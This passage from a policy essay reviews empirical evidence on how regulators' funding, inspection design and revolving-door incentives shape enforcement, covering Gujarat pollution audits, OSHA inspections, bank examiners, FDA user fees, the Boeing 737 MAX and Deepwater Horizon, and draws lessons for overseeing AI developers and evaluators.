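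The board targeted its inspections well, but far from perfectly. The researchers measured pollution at the comparison plants without giving the board the results. Over the next year, plants at more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than plants that met it, when the average plant received 1.4. The board evidently had some information beyond its own readings, but not much, and according to the model, better monitoring would reduce emissions. The board also tried a cheaper measure. Shortly before the final survey, it sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal obligations, but this had no significant effect on pollution or compliance, which is discouraging for light-touch regulation.

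In Gujarat, a rule requiring equal or random inspections would have weakened enforcement. A legislature might impose such a rule to stop a regulator from using its discretion to protect its friends. Kang and Silveira reach a similar conclusion about penalties for polluters. They find that regulators who punished similar violations differently were mostly responding to differences in polluters' compliance costs, and that removing their discretion would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm. Discretion can still hide favouritism, but a legislature that removes it should expect to lose some enforcement.

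Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their emissions by 15% on average after a Clean Air Act inspection. The inspections were not randomly assigned, so something else may have prompted both the inspections and the cuts.

### Random safety inspections in California

Workplace safety shows why random assignment matters so much. Inspectors often visit a workplace because something has gone wrong there, so inspected sites can look more dangerous than the rest even if inspections help. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary statistical adjustments can leave highly inaccurate results. (OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety.)

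California's Division of Occupational Safety and Health inspects some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspections took place between 1996 and 2006, and the researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries in the four years before and after each one, the Daily Herald reported. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the uninspected firms, according to Blanding (2012), in *OSHA Inspections*.

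Companies often object that inspections destroy jobs. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the study had found no effect on employment or wages, and no damage to sales, credit ratings or firms' survival. The study covered only 818 workplaces, so it could have missed a small effect. The sample consisted of single-plant firms, so the result may not apply to large companies.

A much larger federal study found a weaker effect. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the same three researchers followed 13,251 of them. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4% over about four years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07),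 and the foundation calls it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. Like the California study, the federal study found no significant effects on business.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. The smaller estimate, about 0.8 injuries per inspection, covers a different period and makes no allowance for the roughly one-quarter of workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected within the next three years. The researchers committed to the method behind the smaller estimate before they saw the results, so it is the safer one. An inspection cost OSHA only about $3,400, or $4,250 per serious injury avoided on the smaller estimate and about $1,400 on the larger. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up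 to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most.

Random visits probably helped more in the United States than in Gujarat for two reasons. OSHA chose randomly among workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, so its random visits still went to dangerous sites, whereas Gujarat's inspectors were already visiting the worst plants before the random visits began. American employers also bear part of the cost of injuries through workers' compensation, so removing a hazard can save them money, while a textile factory saves nothing when the river downstream is cleaner.

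### Payment, choice and penalties

Only the audit experiment changed who paid for the checks. The inspection studies covered only public officials, with no comparison group of industry-funded inspectors, so they cannot show that tax funding made those officials effective. But federal OSHA depends on appropriations from Congress, and its inspections seem to have prevented injuries at a low cost, so an inspectorate can evidently do useful work on a budget that politicians set every year.

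In the audit experiment, the plant's loss of control over the choice of auditor may have mattered as much as the source of the money. Under the new system, the highest and lowest fees differed by only about $350. Duflo and colleagues report that plants that installed pollution-control equipment spent an average of $17,000 on it, so many could have offered a bribe larger than that difference. In Laffont and Tirole's model, such a small reward keeps an auditor honest only if secret payments are very inefficient or the plant has little to lose from a truthful report. Both conditions are plausible here. It is risky to bribe an auditor whom the plant has never met and may never see again, and a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to fear the board.

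The effect of both reforms in Gujarat depended on penalties. Honest audits led plants to clean up mainly where the board was likely to act on them, and extra inspections without extra penalties changed little. A government that made AI evaluators fully independent but told the regulator to go easy on companies should expect to learn more about them without changing their behavior much.

### How far factories resemble AI developers

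Gujarat's auditors used standard instruments to measure quantities with legal limits, so someone else could repeat a measurement days later and learn whether the first was honest. Some checks on AI developers can be repeated in the same way. With the same access to the model, a second team could rerun a developer's published safety test or confirm that the model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. An assessment of whether a model could help someone cause a disaster is much harder to recheck, because there is no agreed unit or limit and two competent teams could honestly disagree. Paying evaluators to match a second team's assessment might then reward them for guessing what that team would write.

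At least 34 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, which made it easy to pair auditors with plants they did not know. AI also has only a handful of frontier developers and qualified evaluators, so the same people would keep meeting, and an evaluator might hope for a job or other work from a developer that could not hire it directly for an assessment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. AI evaluators would probably need longer assignments too, but these would bring back some of the familiarity that random assignment is meant to prevent. They add that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect, although recent American experience suggests that this does not keep reporting reliable without oversight. Anyone who proposes a similar central pool for AI assessments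 has to solve these problems as well as the problem of payment.

Counting accidents will not show whether inspections of AI developers work. The federal study covered more than 13,000 workplaces, which averaged roughly 20 serious injuries each over four years, and the effect of an inspection was still hard to distinguish from chance. A dozen frontier developers might have no catastrophe in four years whether or not anyone inspected them.

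A regulator could instead test its evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They did not need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution naturally varied enough for repeat measurements to expose false readings. An AI regulator could train a model with a known dangerous flaw, mix it in with ordinary models, and count how many evaluators find and report the flaw.

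## Statistical studies of bank, drug, securities and patent regulators

Governments don't assign national regulators at random, so researchers look for laws that happened to have a similar effect. A law might send two agencies to the same bank in turn, or set a deadline or a pay threshold without regard to any one company's conduct. If regulators then treat similar companies differently, the law is a plausible cause. This reasoning holds only if companies and officials could not choose how the law applied to them, and in some of these studies they had a good deal of choice.

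### Two regulators for the same bank

American banks choose their regulators, which makes simple comparisons between agencies unreliable. The OCC supervises banks with national charters, while a bank with a state charter is supervised by its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). If state departments give better ratings, they may be lenient, or sound banks may prefer state charters.

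*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a fixed rotation of examiners. State and federal examiners have taken turns at most small, healthy state-chartered banks since a 1994 law meant to spare banks two examinations in the same year. Examinations are 12 or 18 months apart, depending on the bank's size. Banks do not choose which examiners come next, and the schedule does not depend on their finances. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium and block a merger.

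The study covers 1996 to 2010 and compares each bank with itself. In simplified form, the rating of bank *i* in quarter *t* is

$$\text{rating}_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta F_{it} + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where *α* is the bank's usual rating, *δ* is whatever affected all banks in that quarter, *F* is 1 if federal examiners gave the rating and 0 if the state did, and *ε* is everything else. Since the schedule determines *F*, a positive *β* means that federal examiners are harsher on the same bank.

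Federal examiners were harsher than state examiners by about a third of the amount by which a bank's rating typically varied over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 of a point after its first federal examination and improved by 0.05 at the next state examination. Some banks made their accounts look better in the six months before federal examiners arrived, so the true gap is probably wider.

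The gap was largest for the management component, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Some of that judgement is personal. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Noisy Experts?* that bank examiners use significant discretion in their ratings. But differences between individual examiners should mostly average out over many examinations, and they can't easily explain a gap that has the same direction in most states.

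These findings don't show whether federal or state examiners were right. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that federal examiners were needlessly severe. A bank reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits while under federal supervision than while under state supervision, but its lending grew just as fast. Strictness therefore did not seem to reduce credit, at least in the short run.

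They also tested whether leniency did harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider where the state's bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. That is weak evidence, because a bad local economy could both sink banks and make state examiners reluctant to downgrade them. A better test, on individual banks, found that a bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later if federal examiners had previously rated it more harshly than the state had, by one standard deviation more than usual. This held after the researchers allowed for the bank's average rating and for how much the two sides disagreed in either direction. Actual failures were too rare to use, so the test relied on problem banks, which are those rated 4 or 5. The same agencies assign those ratings, so the test partly uses examiners' opinions to check examiners' opinions.

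Before the rotation began, both regulators oversaw a state-chartered bank every year. Afterwards, the federal team came only every other time. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) compared the banks that entered the rotation with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The banks in the rotation got better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans, probably because supervision became looser when the stricter regulator came half as often. In the abstract of their draft, they stated that inconsistent oversight makes regulation less effective, but in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, they wrote only that it "may" do so.

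### Why the state examiners were softer

State examiners were most lenient with banks when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap between state and federal examiners by about 50%, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. Agarwal and colleagues infer that state regulators were protecting local jobs and lending. This looks like light-touch regulation adopted to help the local economy, at the time when weak banks most needed attention. It isn't capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the banks need not have done anything to bring it about.

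Examiners' lack of skill also seems to have mattered. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave banks ratings closer to those of the federal agencies. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget per dollar of bank assets made a clear difference. If this carries over to AI, a legislature that funds more posts at a regulator should also ask whether the people hired can understand a frontier developer's work.

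The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation for leniency, since neither states' integrity rankings nor their counts of officials convicted of corrupt practices predicted it. States where the legislature had a say over the banking department's funds tended to have softer examiners, which would fit Laffont and Tirole's warning that companies can go to legislators instead of the regulator. But this pattern disappeared once the researchers considered all their measures together, so it is only a hint.

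They also looked for leniency linked to later jobs, using online CVs to work out what share of each state's former examiners had gone into finance. States with a higher share were stricter. They took this as evidence against the revolving-door explanation, reasoning that banks hire good examiners and good examiners find more problems. The test doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the prospect of a bank job could make some examiners lenient and also attract more capable people. In that case, the result only shows that the second effect was larger.

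Recent work suggests that weak action is a bigger problem than ignorance. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. In terms of Becker's rule, they are good at detection, so what they do next largely determines whether a failing bank faces its losses early or late. The paper also finds that supervisors play an important part in making troubled banks recognise losses and in closing those that fail. AI regulators can't count on predicting failures as well, since bank supervisors can draw on standardised quarterly accounts and a long record of past failures.

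### Did the fees make them lenient?

The state departments and the federal agencies also had different sources of income. States pay for bank supervision with fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge these banks nothing for an examination. The rotation study can't establish that fees made the states more lenient, because state and federal regulators also differ in pay, training and concern for local jobs, and all of these change along with the funding when a bank rotates between them.

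Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees, so they used bank size as a proxy. State examiners' extra leniency was about 30% greater for a bank one standard deviation larger than average. Fees could explain this, but large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch regulators. In some states the banking department may not receive the fees, because they go into the state's general fund. New banks were also more common in states with more lenient examiners, which suggests that leniency attracts business, whether or not the department keeps the fees.

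Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, came closer to isolating the effect of fees. Bank regulators base their fees on a bank's assets, and the rate changes abruptly at certain sizes. A bank's complexity, workforce and importance to the local economy change smoothly with size, so they can't explain a sudden change in supervision at those points. Kisin and Manela concluded that regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees, and that those banks took more risk.

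This is the most direct statistical evidence that fee income can weaken a regulator, and it is consistent with the idea that officials are lenient when strictness could cost their agency money. The bank's ability to leave its regulator is probably part of the reason, as it was at the Office of Thrift Supervision. The study compares larger fees with smaller ones, so it cannot show how the same regulator would behave if it were funded by an appropriation.

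### Drug fees and their deadlines

Drug companies cannot switch to another American regulator, but under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 they pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and in return the FDA promises to decide most applications by a deadline. The target has been 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008).

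The fees never fully replaced tax money. The law allows the FDA to collect them only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug review above a set level, so legislators cannot use the industry's money to cut spending below that level. But the industry's share has grown large. In 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews. By the early 2020s, according to FDA fact sheets, the industry paid for about two-thirds of the agency's whole human-drug programme, which covers more than new drug reviews. Congress has to renew the law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry. The current version expires in September 2027.

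Daniel Carpenter, who later co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, suspected that the deadlines led reviewers to rush. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or acquired a "black box" warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. They originally reported such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the rest.

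The FDA objected immediately. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, said that it approves the great majority of new drugs on the deadline or shortly before it, but in the study's data only about a quarter of approvals came that close. Carpenter admitted in a 151-page memo that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed some too. He published his data and a correction. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008), the new figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

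The conclusion held after the correction, but it depends on very few drugs. Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 12% and 6%, a gap that could well be due to chance. Two databases disagree about several black box warnings and about which approvals came near a deadline, so an error of three drugs is possible.

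Reviewers also choose when to finish, so the comparison is much harder to interpret than the bank rotation. They may approve a simple drug early and argue over a troubling one until time runs out, in which case the drug's problems caused both the delay and the later warning. But difficult drugs should also be common among those approved after the deadline, which were in the comparison group, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. A further analysis by Carpenter and others in 2012 again linked time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had also written the agency's letter about the original study.

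In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Tomas Philipson and co-authors instead estimated what patients gained from faster approval. They put the benefit of the user fee laws at up to 310,000 life-years. Even on extreme assumptions, they estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of no more than 56,000 life-years. They calculated the benefit by converting the economic value of selling drugs sooner into life-years, rather than by counting lives saved, so the result depends on how well sales reflect health. Their estimate of the harm covers only withdrawn drugs, but most of the safety problems in a study like Carpenter's could be warnings on drugs that stayed on sale.

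The two findings can both be true. Faster reviews could have saved many lives overall even though rushed approvals let through several dangerous drugs. If so, the FDA should keep the extra reviewers and allow more time for hard cases. Neither study isolates the effect of industry funding, because Congress could have used taxes to pay for the same reviewers and set the same deadlines. But companies that pay for a regulator have an obvious reason to ask for speed and are well placed to get it. AI developers, who may want to release a model within weeks, would presumably ask for the same.

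### Officials who leave for industry

Studies of the revolving door disagree more sharply. Ed deHaan and co-authors, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. A lawyer who hoped to join a private firm could have gone easy on its clients, or fought hard to show off skills the firm would want. On the whole, they found that lawyers who later left to defend companies had been at least as tough as their colleagues, though they saw some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

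Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found much more worrying evidence in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), a study of examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners later join law firms that file patent applications for clients. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that eventually hired them, even after the researchers accounted for some firms having better applications and some examiners being more generous to every firm. Much of the favouritism also extended to other firms that might have hired the examiner, which is more consistent with examiners hoping for a job than with repaying a promise of one. The patents granted in this way were cited less, a sign of lower quality.

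Both results could be right, because the two jobs reward different behaviour. An SEC lawyer argues against opposing lawyers, often in public, and the firms they represent can see who is good. A patent examiner usually decides alone, with no opponent to object to a lenient decision. The examiner can therefore favour a firm at almost no risk, and the firm benefits directly. An AI evaluator who writes a confidential report on an unreleased model is in much the same position as the patent examiner. A regulator could make the job more like the SEC lawyer's by having a second team argue against release, or by publishing the findings.

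*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) measured how much American federal officials value the chance to leave for industry jobs. Restrictions on what federal employees may do after leaving government apply once their base salary passes a threshold. Payroll data on 22 million federal employees show salaries clustered just below that threshold, mainly in agencies with broad regulatory powers, which suggests that some officials limit their pay to avoid the restrictions. According to an earlier draft, about 32% of regulators in the agencies concerned did so, giving up about 5% of the pay they could have earned. The draft also linked this behaviour to fewer and less costly rules.

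The cluster is good evidence of motive, because it is hard to think of another reason to turn down a pay rise at exactly that salary. The effect on rules is more doubtful, since officials who plan to leave may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Kalmenovitz and colleagues became more cautious too, calling their evidence "causal" in their July 2023 draft and "systematic" by October.

Companies may also hire former officials for what they know. National Affairs' *have some money* describes a study which found that firms recruit from their own regulators when they see a need to reduce risk, and that there is little direct evidence of favours in return. But Lambert's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* found that American banks that lobbied were less likely to face severe enforcement action, and that lobbyists who had held public office were more effective at preventing it. This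 is weaker evidence than the patent study, because banks that lobby differ from those that don't, but it covers help that former officials give banks after leaving office, which a study of their conduct in office would miss.

People can also hold both roles at once. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2019) report in *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?* that nearly 30% of American banks have a board member who serves or has served the Federal Reserve as a director or on an advisory council. These banks adjusted their borrowing to the risks they ran less than other banks did, and shifted more of their risk onto the public. The Federal Reserve's income does not depend on any of these banks, so if these connections weakened supervision, fees were not the reason.

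A flat salary fails the condition for honesty in Laffont and Tirole's model, which may be a reason to pay officials better. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026), in *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, studied reforms that tied regulators' pay more closely to their performance. The reforms increased effort and output but also sped up departures to industry. Those who left had starting salaries 53% higher than those of comparable regulators whom the reforms had not affected. Performance pay may have shown private employers which officials were best. An AI regulator that adopted performance pay could get better evaluations and then lose the people who wrote them, so it would need enough money to match at least some outside offers.

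### Why no study settles the choice between taxes and fees

A useful study would compare two regulators with the same work and powers, one funded wholly by taxpayers and the other wholly by companies. The regulators' sources of income show that none of the main studies does this.

| Study | Who pays the regulator | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Banks pay the states; the Federal Reserve uses its own earnings and the FDIC uses insurance premiums | Which agency examined the bank |
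| Kisin and Manela | Banks | How much each bank paid |
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn | Taxpayers and drug companies | How close approval was to a deadline |
| deHaan and co-authors | Markets pay fees, but Congress largely sets the SEC's budget | Lawyers' later careers |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent applicants and owners, with spending approved by Congress | Examiners' later careers |

The federal bank examiners, who were the strictest officials in the rotation study, were not funded by taxes. The Federal Reserve earns its income mainly from the securities it holds, and the FDIC collects insurance premiums from banks. Neither agency has to ask Congress for its budget, and neither charges banks for examinations. Their record is therefore better evidence for protecting a regulator's income from both politicians and individual companies than for funding the regulator through appropriations.

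The careers studies have a similar problem. The SEC's lawyers, who mostly stayed tough, worked under a budget set by Congress, while the patent examiners worked for an office funded by fees. That contrast is not good evidence for appropriations. The patent office collects some of its fees only when it grants or renews a patent, which gives the whole office a reason to be generous. Litigation and patent examination also differ in so many other ways that two cases can't show what funding contributed.

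Governments also choose how to fund a regulator for reasons connected with its work. Across countries, central banks that supervise banks are more likely to use public money, while separate financial authorities more often charge the industry. Comparing their records would therefore mix the effects of funding with those of being a central bank. The cleanest test would be a country that moved an existing regulator from taxes to fees, or the reverse, and changed nothing else. In practice, reforms change several things at once. The 1992 drug law brought new money, staff and deadlines together, so researchers could measure their combined effect but not how much of it was due to the source of the money.

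## Tax-funded regulators that failed: aircraft and offshore drilling

Official inquiries into disasters can trace how a regulator missed a danger, though they can't isolate the effect of funding either. Several examined two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose design the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved. Others examined the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) oversaw. Both agencies depended on Congress for their budgets, and they got much of their information from the companies they regulated.

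### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA gets most of its money from taxes on airline tickets, air freight and aviation fuel, and the rest from general tax revenue. Congress decides every year how much the agency can spend. The FAA doesn't charge American manufacturers for approving a design, and they can't take their aircraft to another American regulator. The FAA therefore had no fees to lose by offending Boeing.

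The FAA has strong powers. An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA can refuse either certificate, and it can ground a whole fleet.

In practice, Boeing employees do much of the checking. Since 2009 the company has run a certification unit under the Organization Designation Authorization scheme. Members of the unit can declare on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the agency's rules. The engineers who did this work used to be chosen by the FAA and report directly to it, but under the new scheme Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. This resembles the system that failed in Gujarat, except that factories there only hired their auditors, while Boeing employed its checkers full-time. By the time of the crashes the unit had about 1,500 members,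 and the FAA office that supervised it had just over 40 staff.

The MAX was the latest version of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than on earlier versions, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, found that this happened in both crashes.

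The FAA divided its approval of the MAX into 87 plans. It delegated 28 of them to Boeing's unit early on and 79 by the time it certified the plane, including work on MCAS. Meanwhile, Boeing made the software much more powerful. The original version acted only at high speed, and only when it detected both a steep angle and a strong g-force. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down, by 0.6 of a degree. In 2016, test flights showed that the plane also handled poorly at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speed too. The new version could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly, and no longer needed to detect a strong g-force.

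Some of the FAA's test pilots knew about this change, but the engineers responsible for judging the system's safety did not, nor did the officials who decided how much training pilots would need. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing had a strong reason to make the new plane seem as similar to the old one as possible, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

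Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Members of the certification unit knew about this test, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the unit members who replied reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

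Boeing was only partly responsible for the FAA's ignorance. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), a report by the inspector general of the FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee went further, arguing that the regulatory system itself was at fault if a plane that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months.

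The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people, for a total of 346. China grounded the plane the next day, but the FAA waited until 13 March, after most other regulators had acted. The FAA had learned a great deal about MCAS since October, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse for this delay than for the original approval.

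### What happened to the reforms at Boeing

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new members of a company's certification unit and can fine companies whose managers interfere with unit members. It must also review a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. These changes closely address what went wrong with MCAS, but two months later the DOT Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations.

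In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel during production and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, mainly blamed Boeing but also criticised the FAA for failing to make the company correct repeated production faults. The FAA's head told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The fault was in the plane's production, not its design, so the accident doesn't show that the 2020 law failed. But it suggests that the FAA had fixed the part of its oversight that had just caused a scandal and left a similar weakness elsewhere.

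In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, which it described as the most the law allowed, for hundreds of alleged violations. Among them, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a plane that the member had found did not comply. Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66 billion, so the proposed fine equaled roughly 25 minutes of sales. The 3% cap in the EU's AI Act would allow a fine of about $2 billion for a company of that size.

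The FAA's control of production gave it a much stronger sanction. After the door-plug accident, it limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month and only gradually raised the limit to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). It had also taken over the final airworthiness checks on the MAX in 2019 and on the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing alternated weeks on these checks, and in July 2026 the FAA handed them all back to Boeing because both sides had been reaching similar findings.

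Comparing two sets of checks is sensible and resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the Gujarat engineers came without warning, whereas Boeing knew which weeks it would do the checks. The comparison also covered finished planes, so it could not show whether Boeing's unit would now report a dangerous design. The FAA has kept some leverage. In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing must still pass an FAA audit before it delivers planes from a new MAX production line.

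### Why the FAA missed MCAS

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture". Its best evidence is a dispute over the cables that control the MAX's rudder. FAA specialists wanted more protection in case debris from a broken engine cut the cables. Boeing objected, and FAA managers overruled their own specialists. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because Boeing acted and the FAA's position shifted in its favour. MCAS fits the test less well. Officials can't knowingly ignore a danger that a company has hidden from them, so the original approval looks more like a failure of information than capture.

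Republicans on the House committee called its report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the case against the FAA is hard to dismiss as party politics, because the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, was also highly critical. Its investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced a simulator test during the MAX's recertification, after both crashes, and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

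The FAA delegated certification work partly because it was short of money. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion, when the whole agency's budget was around $17 billion. However, to catch MCAS, the FAA only needed a few engineers to follow new software that could push the plane's nose down. It had enough staff for that if it had recognised which of the 87 plans mattered most. Expertise and good judgement about which work to keep in-house would probably have helped more than a larger budget spread evenly.

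In October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash and with the industry's support, Congress also passed a law requiring the FAA to make fuller use of delegation. The law came too late to affect the approval of the MAX, but it continued a policy that legislators had favoured for years. Companies could ask Congress to change the FAA's instructions, so they did not need to influence its budget.

### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

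Congress also set the MMS's budget each year. General taxes paid for part of it, and the agency covered the rest with some of the rent that oil companies paid on offshore leases. Because Congress controlled the total, the agency could not raise more money by keeping companies happy. The rents it kept were also much smaller than the royalties it collected for the government, which were about $10 billion a year according to E&E News (2008).

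The MMS had more jobs than the FAA. From its creation in 1982, it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties, wrote the safety rules and inspected the rigs. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the national commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the agency had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling. This conflict differs from the one that industry fees create, because most of the money went to the Treasury rather than to the MMS. Presidents and legislators therefore stood to lose revenue if safety rules slowed production.

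About 55 inspectors covered more than 3,500 platforms and drilling rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, or over 60 each. They brought little more than checklists and pencils, and many had little or no practical experience of deepwater drilling when they started, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that the Society of Environmental Journalists summarised in 2010. The work was also getting harder, as the number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009 while the MMS struggled to recruit qualified engineers. According to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010), one federal employee told the commission's staff that the industry had ten times the agency's expertise in containing a deepwater leak.

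Some of its staff were also much too close to the industry. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, found that nearly a third of the staff in one royalty programme had socialised with oil companies and accepted gifts from them. His reports also described drug use and sexual relationships with industry contacts. Devaney attributed the misconduct to a fairly small group, which sold oil and gas that companies had handed over in place of cash royalties. The group had no role in inspecting rigs, so the scandal is poor evidence about safety. A May 2010 report is better evidence, because it found that inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts such as sports tickets, and that one of them had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

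### What the MMS left to the companies

The MMS knew that it was letting companies make many safety decisions for themselves. After drilling a well, a crew can check the cement seal with a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas pushes in. The crew on the Deepwater Horizon misread this test. The MMS did not require the test or have a standard procedure for it, and it had no detailed rules on testing the cement, according to *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The agency had also approved several changes to BP's well design, including some that may have made a blowout more likely.

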